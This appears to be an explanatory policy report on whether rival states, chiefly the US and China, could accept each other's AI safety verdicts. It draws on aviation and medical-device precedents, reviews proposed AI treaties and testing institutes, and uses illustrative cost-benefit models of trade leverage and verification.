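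Rivals can also put pressure on each other's aircraft makers without involving a safety authority. In May 2025 the United States suspended some licences for selling aircraft technology to COMAC, including technology for the C919's engines, and lifted the suspension in July as trade tensions eased. Governments have some reason to keep trade disputes out of certification, because a safety authority that delays an approval to exert pressure risks its reputation for independence, while an export ministry has no such reputation to lose.

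Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have let airlines fly COMAC's regional jet without waiting for the FAA or EASA. None of them makes jet airliners, so they have no manufacturer to protect and no comparable approval to ask for in return. The prospect of trade has been enough to produce agreements between China and the West but not to get an airliner approved, much as it was with the American and European medicines annex before 2017.

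### How Switzerland lost recognition for medical devices

In the two aviation cases, a real safety question makes the effect of politics hard to isolate. Switzerland's dispute with the EU over medical devices is clearer, because the two sides had nearly the same safety rules. Their recognition agreement depends on keeping the rules equivalent, so whenever the EU changes its law on a type of product, Switzerland adapts its own, and a joint committee then updates the relevant chapter.

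New EU rules on medical devices began to apply on 26 May 2021, and Switzerland had rewritten its law to match them. But the European Commission declined to update the mutual recognition agreement's chapter on devices until the two sides settled a much broader framework agreement, covering how Switzerland would follow changes in EU law and who would resolve disputes. The Swiss government had reservations, particularly about wages and immigrants' access to welfare, and it ended the negotiations on 26 May. Recognition lapsed for devices, and a year later for diagnostic tests.

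After the lapse, Swiss manufacturers could still sell in the EU, but they had to appoint a representative there, change their labels and use a certification body that the EU recognised. Swiss Medtech, the industry's association, estimated that this would cost 114 million francs at first and 75 million a year afterwards. The annual figure is about 1.4% of the industry's 5.2 billion francs of exports to the EU. The association wanted recognition restored and may have overstated the cost, but even if its estimate is right, most firms could afford to keep exporting. The burden would be heaviest for small firms, as with other fixed costs of exporting.

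Switzerland kept accepting European certificates unilaterally rather than retaliating by refusing them, though it required foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative. Swiss hospitals depend on imported devices, and some foreign suppliers might not have bothered to get a separate approval for such a small market. In 2022 the Swiss parliament told the government to prepare to accept devices approved outside Europe, such as those cleared by the FDA, which would make the country less dependent on the EU.

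The EU withheld recognition to gain something in another negotiation. No one had found that Swiss certifiers had become less careful by 26 May. The EU did have a reason for its position, because it regarded recognition as a share in its internal market and did not want Switzerland to gain more of the market's benefits without accepting common rules for settling disputes.

In December 2024 the two sides finished negotiating a new package of agreements, which would let them update the recognition agreement again. The Swiss parliament has to approve the package, and it will probably then go to a referendum, so the Swiss government has not expected it to take effect before 2028. If that is right, Swiss device makers will have gone without recognition for almost seven years.

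### How a shared gain becomes a threat

A state that benefits from recognition has something to lose if its partner withdraws. Suppose that the partner threatens to do so unless the state approves a product that its regulator considers doubtful. Looking only at the cost, the state will do better to give way if

p × G > h × D

Here p is the chance that the partner will carry out its threat, G is what the state would then lose, h is the chance that the product is unsafe and D is the damage it would do.

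The exporting state in the earlier example gains $75 million a year from recognition. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the partner means what it says, refusing costs it $15 million on average. Since an unsafe product does $100 million of damage, the state would expect to gain by approving a product that it thought had up to a 15% chance of being unsafe. The more valuable recognition becomes to a country, the more risk its government may accept to keep it.

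The inequality also shows why Canada's short list of aircraft was a sensible compromise. Approving only five jets met the demand and made D smaller, because five jets can do less damage than a longer list could.

Carrying out the threat usually hurts the side that made it too, which affects how seriously the other side takes it. The United States would have disrupted its own airlines and business-jet operators by grounding Canadian aircraft, and it dropped that part of the threat almost immediately. The EU is a far larger market than Switzerland and had proportionally less to lose, so it could let recognition lapse and wait. When both sides gain roughly equally from recognition, each should hesitate to withdraw it. They have less reason to hesitate if they also care about relative gains, as AI powers might, because each may then accept a loss to impose a larger one on the other.

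Such threats can also reduce the value of recognition. A regulator accepts a foreign approval because it believes the foreign authority judged the product on its safety. If a government can obtain an approval by threatening tariffs, other countries have less reason to trust the next approval from the authority that granted it, even if that authority's engineers did nothing wrong. Those countries may then ask for more data or repeat some of the tests, as they did when they lost trust in the FAA, and exporters would lose part of the saving the threat was supposed to protect.

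## Would rivals save anything by accepting each other's verdicts on AI development?

Canada and Switzerland worried about threats to withdraw recognition because it was already saving their exporters money. The United States and China have no such saving to protect in AI, because neither tests the other's projects before they begin and their developers sell each other little. A treaty could create a saving by requiring each side's projects to have the other's approval before they begin, since recognition would then spare both sides a second test. But a second test would probably cost very little compared with the damage a mistaken verdict could do, and each government might welcome the delay that testing caused its rival.

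### Who would give the verdict?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier ideas and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the proposal closest to mutual recognition. The treaty would cover civilian and military projects that use more than a set amount of computing power in training. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would examine each covered model periodically during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would need both the United States and China as members to be effective.

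Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to need to recognise each other's results because of limits on who can test a model, rather than to save work. The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings and testers with security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. The American institute would then accept a Chinese result because it could not get its own, whereas the FDA could always send its inspectors to a French factory.

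In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that firms should need a licence for large training runs, and that a new International AI Organisation should certify the states that regulate those firms. The organisation would assess regulators, much as the FDA assessed European inspectorates. Certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones, which might give states a trade motive that the other proposals lack.

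Several proposals would have one international body make the decision, leaving no foreign verdict to recognise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (total arithmetic operations). Coalition authorities would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would need no approval. The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, so the plan would in effect halt frontier development.

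Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that such a limit last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for developing AI safely. A government might reject those conditions because it weighs the risks differently from the organisation's experts. Finke would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Other plans would move the most dangerous work into a joint laboratory, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium.

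| Proposal | Who decides whether a project may go ahead | Do states accept each other's verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National institutes | Yes |
| International AI Organisation | States that the organisation has certified | Yes, in effect |
| US-China-led halt | Coalition authorities, for medium-sized runs only | No |
| Limit for a fixed period | A new organisation sets the conditions for raising it | No |
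| Joint laboratory | The laboratory's members | No |

A single verdict wouldn't necessarily end duplicate checks. Scher and colleagues assume so little trust that their agreement deliberately supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. The two governments may refuse to sign without this duplication, which regulators that trusted each other would consider wasteful.

### Who tests frontier models now?

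The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release. In 2024, when CAISI had a different name, they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may give CAISI models with some or all safeguards removed. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the agreements build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated.

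In the EU, the AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of these. China has no single official institute, though Scholefield and colleagues cite a study that found five Chinese institutions sharing the work of one. China also requires licences for certain AI systems, according to research cited in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

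Public records show few cases of two bodies testing the same model. Besides the two British-American tests, an international network of ten institutes has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines all three. In the third, on AI agents, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran the models. The United States did not take part. The institutes divided one piece of work among themselves, so the exercise saved none of them a second verdict. Institutes don't publish every test, so the real overlap may be larger.

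The closest thing to a repeat test between rivals was CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025. DeepSeek had already released the models for anyone to download, so CAISI didn't need China's permission to test them. For the same reason, its findings came too late to affect the decision to develop them.

The cost of all this is hard to establish. The reports on the two British-American tests describe the methods and results but not the cost. The developer also has to commit staff time and may have to delay its release.

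### What allies and rivals sell each other

American developers sell their models throughout Europe, so it matters to them what European institutes accept. If each of the network's ten members insisted on its own test of a model, at $5 million a test, the nine repeat tests would cost $45 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects AI companies to want some harmonisation between the institutes. Aircraft makers also wanted to avoid repeat tests, but the saving for AI developers is small so far because they can usually sell a model without an institute's approval.

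Allies also have some of the institutions needed for recognition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, includes an indicator for whether a country's accreditation body has joined one of two worldwide mutual recognition arrangements, which help countries accept each other's laboratory tests and certificates. But these arrangements were designed for products and management systems, and a laboratory's accreditation is little evidence of whether a government should let an AI project continue.

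Trade in frontier models between the United States and China is much smaller. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. DeepSeek and Alibaba let Americans download many of their models for free, and an American company that runs one for its customers keeps the revenue. Official trade statistics don't list AI models separately, so there is no reliable dollar figure for trade in either direction.

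The trade does not seem about to open up, either. Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, and the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments have agreed to work out tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but only for non-sensitive goods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Security fears, company policies and Chinese content rules keep the two markets apart, and accepting each other's verdicts on AI development would not remove any of these.

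### A year's account for two rivals

Suppose a treaty nevertheless requires each side's institute to approve the other's projects. Each country has four projects a year, and a repeat test costs the developer $5 million. The table uses the earlier account of gains to show what one country would gain if the two then accepted each other's verdicts. The figures are invented.

| | $ million a year |
|---|---|
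| S: four repeat tests that its developers avoid | 20 |
| R: its evaluators' freed time | 5 |
| B: its buyers' gain | 0 |
| K: confidence building | −15 |
| Balance before errors | 10 |

B is zero because permission to develop a model in China puts nothing on sale in the United States. To find L, suppose each project the rival permits has a 1% chance of being one that a repeat test would have stopped. With four projects, the expected loss is 4% of the damage from one such error. That exceeds the $10 million balance if an error costs more than $250 million. If an error costs $1 billion, recognition loses $30 million a year, and at $10 billion it loses $390 million a year.

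Damage on that scale is plausible even on a moderate view of AI. The US government put the cost of NotPetya, a computer worm that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion. Scher and colleagues consider a far worse outcome, reporting that many experts see around a 10% chance of human extinction from future AI. No plausible saving on test fees could justify even a small increase in that risk.

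The 1% depends on how good the tests are. Suppose that four in every 100 projects are dangerous and that each institute's tests catch half of those they examine. The home institute would stop two of the four, and a repeat test would stop one of the two it permitted. If the tests caught 90% instead, a repeat would stop fewer than four in every 1,000 permitted projects, and the break-even damage would rise to about $670 million. There is little reason to assume that current tests are that accurate. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results considerably, and the British institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

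This calculation also assumes that the two institutes make different mistakes. If they ran identical tests, the second round of testing would catch nothing the first had missed and could be dropped without loss. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could save each side some work in designing tests, without either accepting the other's verdicts. It could also lead both institutes to miss the same problems.

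K may well be too low. Siddiqui and colleagues examined 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of AI risk they tracked except privacy. That should make common standards easier to write, but it doesn't show that either side's testers would refuse to pass an important national project. The FDA took far longer than it had planned to assess even the inspectorates of friendly European countries.

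### When the second test is slow

Recognition could save a developer money mainly by avoiding delay, since the developer may lose far more while waiting for a repeat test than it pays for the test. Suppose each repeat test delays a project by a month and costs the developer $300 million in idle chips and late revenue. S then rises from $20 million to $1.22 billion, and recognition is worthwhile unless an error costs more than about $30 billion. Delays could recur under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, because institutes would examine each model several times. Aircraft makers had similar complaints about slow foreign validations. People who can test frontier models are also scarce, so R might be much larger than $5 million.

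However, much of this delay could be avoided without mutual recognition. The month is lost only if the second institute starts after the first has finished, and the British and American institutes have already tested a model together.

The American and Chinese governments are also unlikely to allow thorough repeat tests, which would let each country's evaluators study the inner workings of the other's unreleased models. A test in which evaluators only question the model and read its answers would be easier to accept, but it should also be quicker and need fewer specialists. Recognition would therefore save the most by replacing the tests that rivals are least likely to let each other perform.

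### The loss of position

Even a large saving might not persuade a government that wants its rival to wait. P is the loss of position that a state suffers when a rival's project goes ahead, or goes ahead sooner. Recognition is then worthwhile only if

S + R + B > K + L + P

In the original example, if delay costs nothing and an error costs $100 million, L is $4 million, so the state gains $6 million from recognition before subtracting P. If the state would pay $30 million to stop its rival from gaining a month on it, a gain of one week makes P about $7 million, and recognition leaves the state about $1 million worse off.

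Governments appear to value their position relative to rivals far more highly than this. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, more than 200 times the $20 million in the example. The loss was Nvidia's rather than a public expense, and the government later allowed some sales again, but it had accepted that cost to an American exporter.

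Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If repeat tests delay both countries by a month, mutual recognition would speed both up by a month and leave the lead unchanged. The lead could change substantially if recognition helped one country more than the other, for instance because it has more projects or because its own institute approves them more readily.

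P could even be negative for the country in the lead. If a Chinese institute had to approve American projects, it could spend six months on each and erase most of the American lead, and Washington would struggle to prove that the institute was stalling. Boeing faced the same uncertainty while it waited for China to clear the 737 MAX. Recognition would protect American developers from such delays, but the United States would have to give up the same power over Chinese projects.

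### Why an equal gain can still be refused

Political scientists call this concern with a rival's benefit the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco expressed it in a simple formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains, W is what its rival gains, k is how much the state minds falling behind, and U is how much it values the agreement overall. If recognition brings each side $6 million, neither gains on the other, and the agreement is worth $6 million to both, however intense their rivalry. If the state still gains $6 million but its rival gains $14 million, U is 6 − 8k (in millions of dollars), which is negative once k exceeds 0.75.

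AI cooperation could easily benefit one rival more than the other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a leading state may refuse to cooperate because its rival could use what it learns to catch up. Recognition reveals less to a rival than a repeat test would, because the rival's evaluators stay out of the laboratory. But before accepting any verdicts, each side would want to watch the other's evaluators work, and the side that is behind would probably learn more from watching.

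The main reply, which Robert Powell made about military force in 1991, is that a rival's gain matters only if the rival can turn it into a threat. In the same year Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less when there are many states, because a state that refuses every unequal bargain falls behind others that cooperate. Snidal's point is weaker for frontier AI, which two countries dominate. Powell's argument has some support from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Safer Soviet weapons reduced the danger to Americans without making a deliberate attack easier.

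By the same reasoning, neither government should care much if the other's developers save $20 million on tests. It should care more if they build an advanced model, because the model's owner could use it for cyberattacks or weapons research. A recognized verdict both saves the developer the testing fee and lets its project continue.

The talks so far suggest that the US and Chinese governments both care about their position relative to each other. At the 2024 talks in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". President Trump does not want to share the American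 lead. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Each country can therefore imagine that an agreement would make it lose the race.

### Compared with what?

The account so far assumes that, without recognition, each side would repeat the other's tests. The result is quite different if the alternative is a halt to development or no agreement at all.

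| What happens without recognition | Repeat tests saved | Danger from the rival's projects | Rival's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side repeats the other's tests | Four a side | Rises, because some errors go uncaught | Changes little if both had equal delays |
| Development halts | None | Rises, because projects resume | Improves, as does the state's own |
| No agreement | None | Falls if home institutes stop dangerous projects | Worsens if its projects stop more often |

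During a halt on AI development, approvals would be valuable because they would let projects resume. A country with four projects worth $1 billion each would gain $4 billion from having them all approved, but a single international body could approve them just as well. Mutual recognition would add a conflict of interest, because each country could release its own projects by approving them itself. An institute that passes a doubtful AI project might be deciding whether its country keeps up with its main rival, whereas a French inspector who passes a doubtful factory helps one company. The rival country would also face every danger the institute had missed, including those a second test would have missed too.

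Rivals currently have no agreement and no repeat tests to abolish, so S and R are zero. A state that signed would have to pay K. But the rival's projects are already going ahead, so accepting its verdicts adds no new danger, and the treaty helps if the rival's institute stops some projects that would otherwise continue. In the earlier example, the institute stops two in every 100. With four projects a year and damage of $1 billion from each dangerous one, these stops are worth $80 million a year to the other side, several times the cost of confidence building. From this benefit, the state must subtract what it loses when its own institute halts a project.

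*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a conditional treaty because each country may be unwilling to regulate AI alone for fear of giving the other an advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A promise of mutual restraint could address that fear, but only if the rival's institute actually stops dangerous projects.

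Some experts would avoid such promises for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours "parallel" action, in which the two sides compare their methods but neither adopts tests or restrains development only because the other agrees to. Each government would keep judging its own projects, and neither would have to decide whether to trust the other's verdicts.

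## Could a treaty make market access depend on accepted AI safety verdicts?

Governments created part of the trade motive in aviation, since the United States largely closes its market to aircraft from countries without an agreement. The United States and China trade little frontier AI today, but a treaty could create a similar motive. If enough countries refused to buy AI from states that fail to regulate it, a government would need an accepted safety verdict to protect its exporters.

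### How the certification plan would work

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, work out such a treaty in detail. Their proposed International AI Organisation would write minimum safety standards with national regulators and judge whether each member applies them. It would certify jurisdictions (a state and its regulator) and leave the supervision of firms to the regulator. To earn a certificate, a state would have to put the standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them. In one version it would license three activities:

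- developing and deploying models that use more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 FLOP;
- running a firm that trains models above a set size;
- running a data centre above a set size, for example 1,000 specialised chips.

Developers would have to describe their training methods, data and hardware to the regulator before creating a covered model. The licence would therefore include a verdict on the model's development as well as permission to sell it.

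In effect, members would recognise each other's licences. France would admit AI that an American regulator had licensed, because the organisation had vouched for that regulator. No member would have to assess the others' regulators itself.

Members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues would apply the ban to any AI used in developing a product, so a member could turn away a car designed with a model from an uncertified jurisdiction. Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to such jurisdictions.

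The plan borrows from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for aviation, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets standards for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering.

| Step | Intended effect on a government | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the state | All its AI exporters depend on how well it regulates | ICAO, IMO and FATF assess states |
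| Ban imports | Lax regulation costs it foreign customers | The FAA can bar airlines from states that fall short of ICAO standards, and ports can turn away ships |
| Withhold inputs | Lax regulation makes AI harder to build | Groups of states control exports of missile, nuclear and chemical technology |
| Require members to impose both restrictions | Trading with outsiders puts its own certificate at risk | Some IMO rules |
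| Monitor firms for states that ask | Joining becomes cheaper | ICAO and IMO help members to comply |

Treaties are often weak because each member would like the others to bear the cost of punishing a violator. The fourth step addresses this by putting the punishment in each member's law beforehand, so members who wanted to avoid it would have to organise a change to the rules.

Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. They also note that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This increase is good evidence that states will change their laws to keep market access, but weaker evidence that the laws work, because, as the researchers acknowledge, trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

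An earlier proposal for an organisation of the same name, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), was much less ambitious. It predicted that states would resist handing over authority in such a sensitive area, and suggested starting with a forum for policy debate. The 2023 plan partly avoids this problem by leaving enforcement to national law, but a member would still let an outside body decide whether its companies could sell abroad.

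### Three governments decide whether to join

Suppose the organisation exists and several large markets have joined. A government outside it does better to seek certification if

q × (E + N) > C + P

E is the profit the country's exporters would lose each year under the import ban, and N is what the country would lose without foreign chips and other inputs. q is the chance that members enforce these restrictions. C is the cost of regulating to the required standard. P is again the loss of position, here from having to slow or stop some of the country's own projects. The figures in the table are invented and in billions of dollars a year.

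| | Small exporter | European Union | Leading AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: export profits at risk | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| N: loss of inputs | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| q: chance of enforcement | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Expected loss from staying out | 2.7 | 25 | 15 |
| C: cost of regulating | −0.1 | −2 | −3 |
| P: loss of position | 0 | −5 | −100 |
| Net gain from joining | 2.6 | 18 | −88 |

The small exporter sells software built on other countries' models. It joins because it has no frontier projects to stop and the organisation would monitor its firms on request. Its membership does little to restrain frontier development directly, but it does remove one place a developer might have moved to escape regulation.

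The EU already regulates AI, so joining costs it relatively little, and its developers would like their competitors to face similar rules. But the $18 billion gain depends on the leading power joining too. If it stayed out, European companies would have to stop using its models and buying goods made with them. If that cost them $60 billion a year, the EU would lose $42 billion by joining.

The leading power has a large home market and puts a high value on its lead. At a 30% chance of enforcement, it would join only if its loss of position were below $12 billion a year. Even if enforcement were certain, its expected loss from staying out would rise to only $50 billion, less than half the cost of joining. It can also see how much a ban would hurt the EU, which is one reason to doubt that the EU would enforce the ban.

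Lost exports could still outweigh a strategic lead if E were much larger. As companies use AI to design and make more of what they sell, a ban on goods made with uncertified AI could cover a large part of an advanced economy's exports. If E were $400 billion, slightly more than a one-in-four chance of enforcement would be enough to make the leading power join. But members would have to give up far more imports to enforce the ban, so q would probably fall as E rose.

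P could also be smaller, perhaps close to zero if the rules slowed the main rival equally and left the lead unchanged. Joining would then be worth $12 billion a year to the leading power, but it would first have to believe that the organisation could tell whether its rival was complying. That is difficult under the 2023 plan, because national regulators would inspect their own firms to keep trade secrets from leaking. The organisation would see a country's laws and its regulator's resources, but might not notice if the regulator quietly exempted an important project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency whose own auditors might eventually enter data centres. These auditors would be harder to deceive, but they would also learn more that a rival could use.

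Withholding inputs puts less pressure on China because the United States already restricts chip sales there. Under the plan, a state would need a certificate to receive chips, but the certificate would not guarantee them. China could therefore adopt the standards, pass the assessment and still be refused. To make chips a reward for certification, Washington would have to promise to sell them to a certified rival, giving up a restriction it uses to protect its lead.

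### Can anyone tell which goods involve uncertified AI?

If states were certified, the importing country's officials would need to know only where a company had trained the AI, not whether the regulator there was good enough. Finding this out might be fairly simple for a model sold as an online service, because the seller is usually a known company. It would be harder for a machine part, because one designed with a model from an uncertified state looks like any other.

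The timber trade has a similar problem, because buyers can't tell by looking whether wood was harvested sustainably. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies forests, therefore audits every company that handles the wood on its way to market. Trager and colleagues point out that digital files can carry marks of ownership and proof that nobody has altered them. These methods help an honest seller prove where a model came from, but a company that wanted to hide its use of a model could leave it out of the records.

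Open models are even harder to trace. A factory in a certified country could download a Chinese model, run it on its own computers and sell the resulting product at home. Customs officers could not inspect the product because it would never cross a border, so the factory's government would have to find out what software the engineers had used.

Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that only one owner can hold at a time. The 2023 plan suggests exploring a registry that gives each specialised chip a unique number. Members could probably enforce restrictions on chips and online AI services reasonably well, but not on everything that AI had helped to design. If they limited the import ban to what they could trace, E in the example would be closer to $40 billion than to $400 billion.

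Trade law also favours a narrower ban. A country that barred goods because of how they were designed could face a challenge at the WTO, as the United States did over its ban on some shrimp imports. Trager and colleagues expect the exceptions for safety and national security to cover the restrictions, as long as they reduce risk effectively and no less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. A ban that missed most of its target goods would be hard to defend on those grounds.

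### Would large markets shut each other out?

When the FAA bars the airlines of a small country with poor oversight, Americans hardly notice. Barring American or Chinese AI would disrupt companies throughout the importing country, and the excluded power could retaliate. The US threat to ground Canadian aircraft showed how quickly a government may back down when its own citizens use the product.

Trager and colleagues also observe that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council share interests in aviation and nuclear non-proliferation, the fields the plan borrows from, but have somewhat divergent interests in AI regulation. To keep the leading AI states involved, they suggest reserving seats for those states on the governing board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for states with advanced nuclear technology. This might persuade them to join, but it would also give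 them influence over any decision to withdraw their own certificates.

Requiring members to enforce the treaty would make small members more reliable, since any that broke the rules would lose market access. The requirement would work less well against a large member, because the others would have to shut it out too. The 2023 plan concedes that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to follow. Members would then be free to choose whether to enforce the agreement, if it survived at all.

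Trager, Kreps and Harack (*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*) think a few large participants could start the agreement without every major power and use their trade policies to draw in others. A group that included the United States and the EU could put heavy pressure on most countries to join. China would be the hardest to persuade, since it could sell in its own market and to other countries that stayed out.

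### What the European Union can already withhold

The EU has some of this leverage without a treaty. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may request that the developer reduce the risk. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, so it has had little time to show how willing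 it is to use them against a major foreign developer.

In these cases the Commission reaches its own verdict. Neither article obliges it to accept a verdict from an American or Chinese institute, so a foreign developer can't use approval at home to avoid a European evaluation.

The EU's AI Act provides for mutual recognition in its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. *Article 39* allows testing bodies outside the EU to do the work of European ones if their country has an agreement with the EU. The outside bodies must meet the same requirements as European ones or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127* calls for the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose and cites the EU's WTO commitments. As in most such agreements, the importing side's rules would still apply.

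Article 39 names no partner country, and it is unclear whether any agreement yet covers this work. The 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act (on EUR-Lex) refers to delays in preparing the EU's technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for checking compliance. Until the standards exist, a foreign laboratory can't easily test a product against them.

### Calls for mutual recognition

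Recent calls for countries to recognise each other's AI safety standards mostly rely on the familiar argument that this would lower compliance costs. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers may move to countries with looser rules, and that small companies can't afford to follow dozens of different regimes. He wants governments to recognise core safety standards and accept certificates based on international technical standards. To sell a model, developers would also have to keep auditable records of how they trained and tested it.

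Companies would save money under this plan, and countries with few regulators could use safety assessments done by others. A state that attracts developers through lax rules would have less reason to agree. Marwala's main answer to such a state is to make market access conditional, which would work only if important markets enforced the condition.

His plan also needs certificates that give some evidence of safety. He would rely particularly on the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a certificate under this standard shows that an organisation has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks. It does not show that any particular system is safe, so it is closer to a factory inspection than to the approval of a medicine.

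In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) expects states to recognise each other's assessments of ordinary compliance voluntarily, because differences between their rules are expensive. For the most serious dangers, namely loss of control over frontier AI and its misuse in biological, cyber or military attacks, he proposes a binding agreement. It would cover models that exceed a compute threshold somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier models.

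Stauffacher would seek support for the binding part by offering countries without frontier developers help in adapting open models and pooling computing power. He does not expect lower compliance costs to win that support. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty made a similar offer, promising peaceful technology in return for restraint, but he warns that many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise. Stauffacher's offer could attract states that export little AI and so have little to fear from an import ban. It would do less to persuade the United States or China, which already have the technology.

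### Safe to sell or safe to build

The EU's powers mainly affect what developers sell. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the ETO AGORA collection of AI laws, excludes from the Act any research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into use. A developer that expects the Commission to restrict a model can therefore still train it and sell it elsewhere.

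Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 billion from a new model, $2 billion of it in Europe. It would spend up to $2 billion to make the model safe enough to sell there. If meeting the European requirements would cost more than that, it will give up the European market and build the model for the other $8 billion. Conditional market access therefore rewards safe deployment. It may also make development safer, since selling one model everywhere is often cheaper than making a separate version for Europe. But it doesn't give the developer's government a reason to stop the project.

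Under the 2023 plan, that government could lose its certificate if it allowed an unlicensed training run, and every AI exporter in the country would then lose foreign customers. Companies uninvolved in the run would therefore have a reason to demand that the government stop it. This pressure could restrain development at home, provided that the exports at risk were large enough and the other members were willing to give up those imports.

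Trager and colleagues' plan would cover only civilian AI. It leaves out systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, partly because arms control is slow and private companies do most of the advanced work. They note that American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. But a government that wanted to continue a forbidden project could take it over. The project would then no longer need foreign customers, so an import ban would not directly affect it. Withholding chips could still slow it down, unless the country could make its own.

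## What could AI rivals gain from recognition besides trade?

A government that an import ban wouldn't hurt might still have reasons to accept a rival's safety verdict. It may want the rival to stop dangerous projects, to keep foreign testers out of its own laboratories, to avoid accidents that begin abroad, or to get something else in exchange. Any of these could be worth far more than the test fees it would save. But a state can get most of them without promising to accept whatever the rival's institute decides.

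### Restraint in exchange for restraint

The United States and China may each be willing to limit AI development only if the other does too. Such a bargain would make both safer without weakening either's position much.

Each side would also be tempted to carry on in secret while the other stopped. Suppose mutual restraint is worth M to a state, compared with unrestrained competition, and cheating would bring it an extra advantage A. If the rival discovers the cheating, the agreement collapses and the state loses both. The state then does better to comply if

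v > A / (M + A)

where v is the chance that the rival finds out. If M is $40 billion and A is $60 billion, v has to exceed 60%. A rival that relied on the home institute's verdicts would learn of a hidden project only through spies or leaks. If that put v at 20%, the state would comply only if A were below $10 billion.

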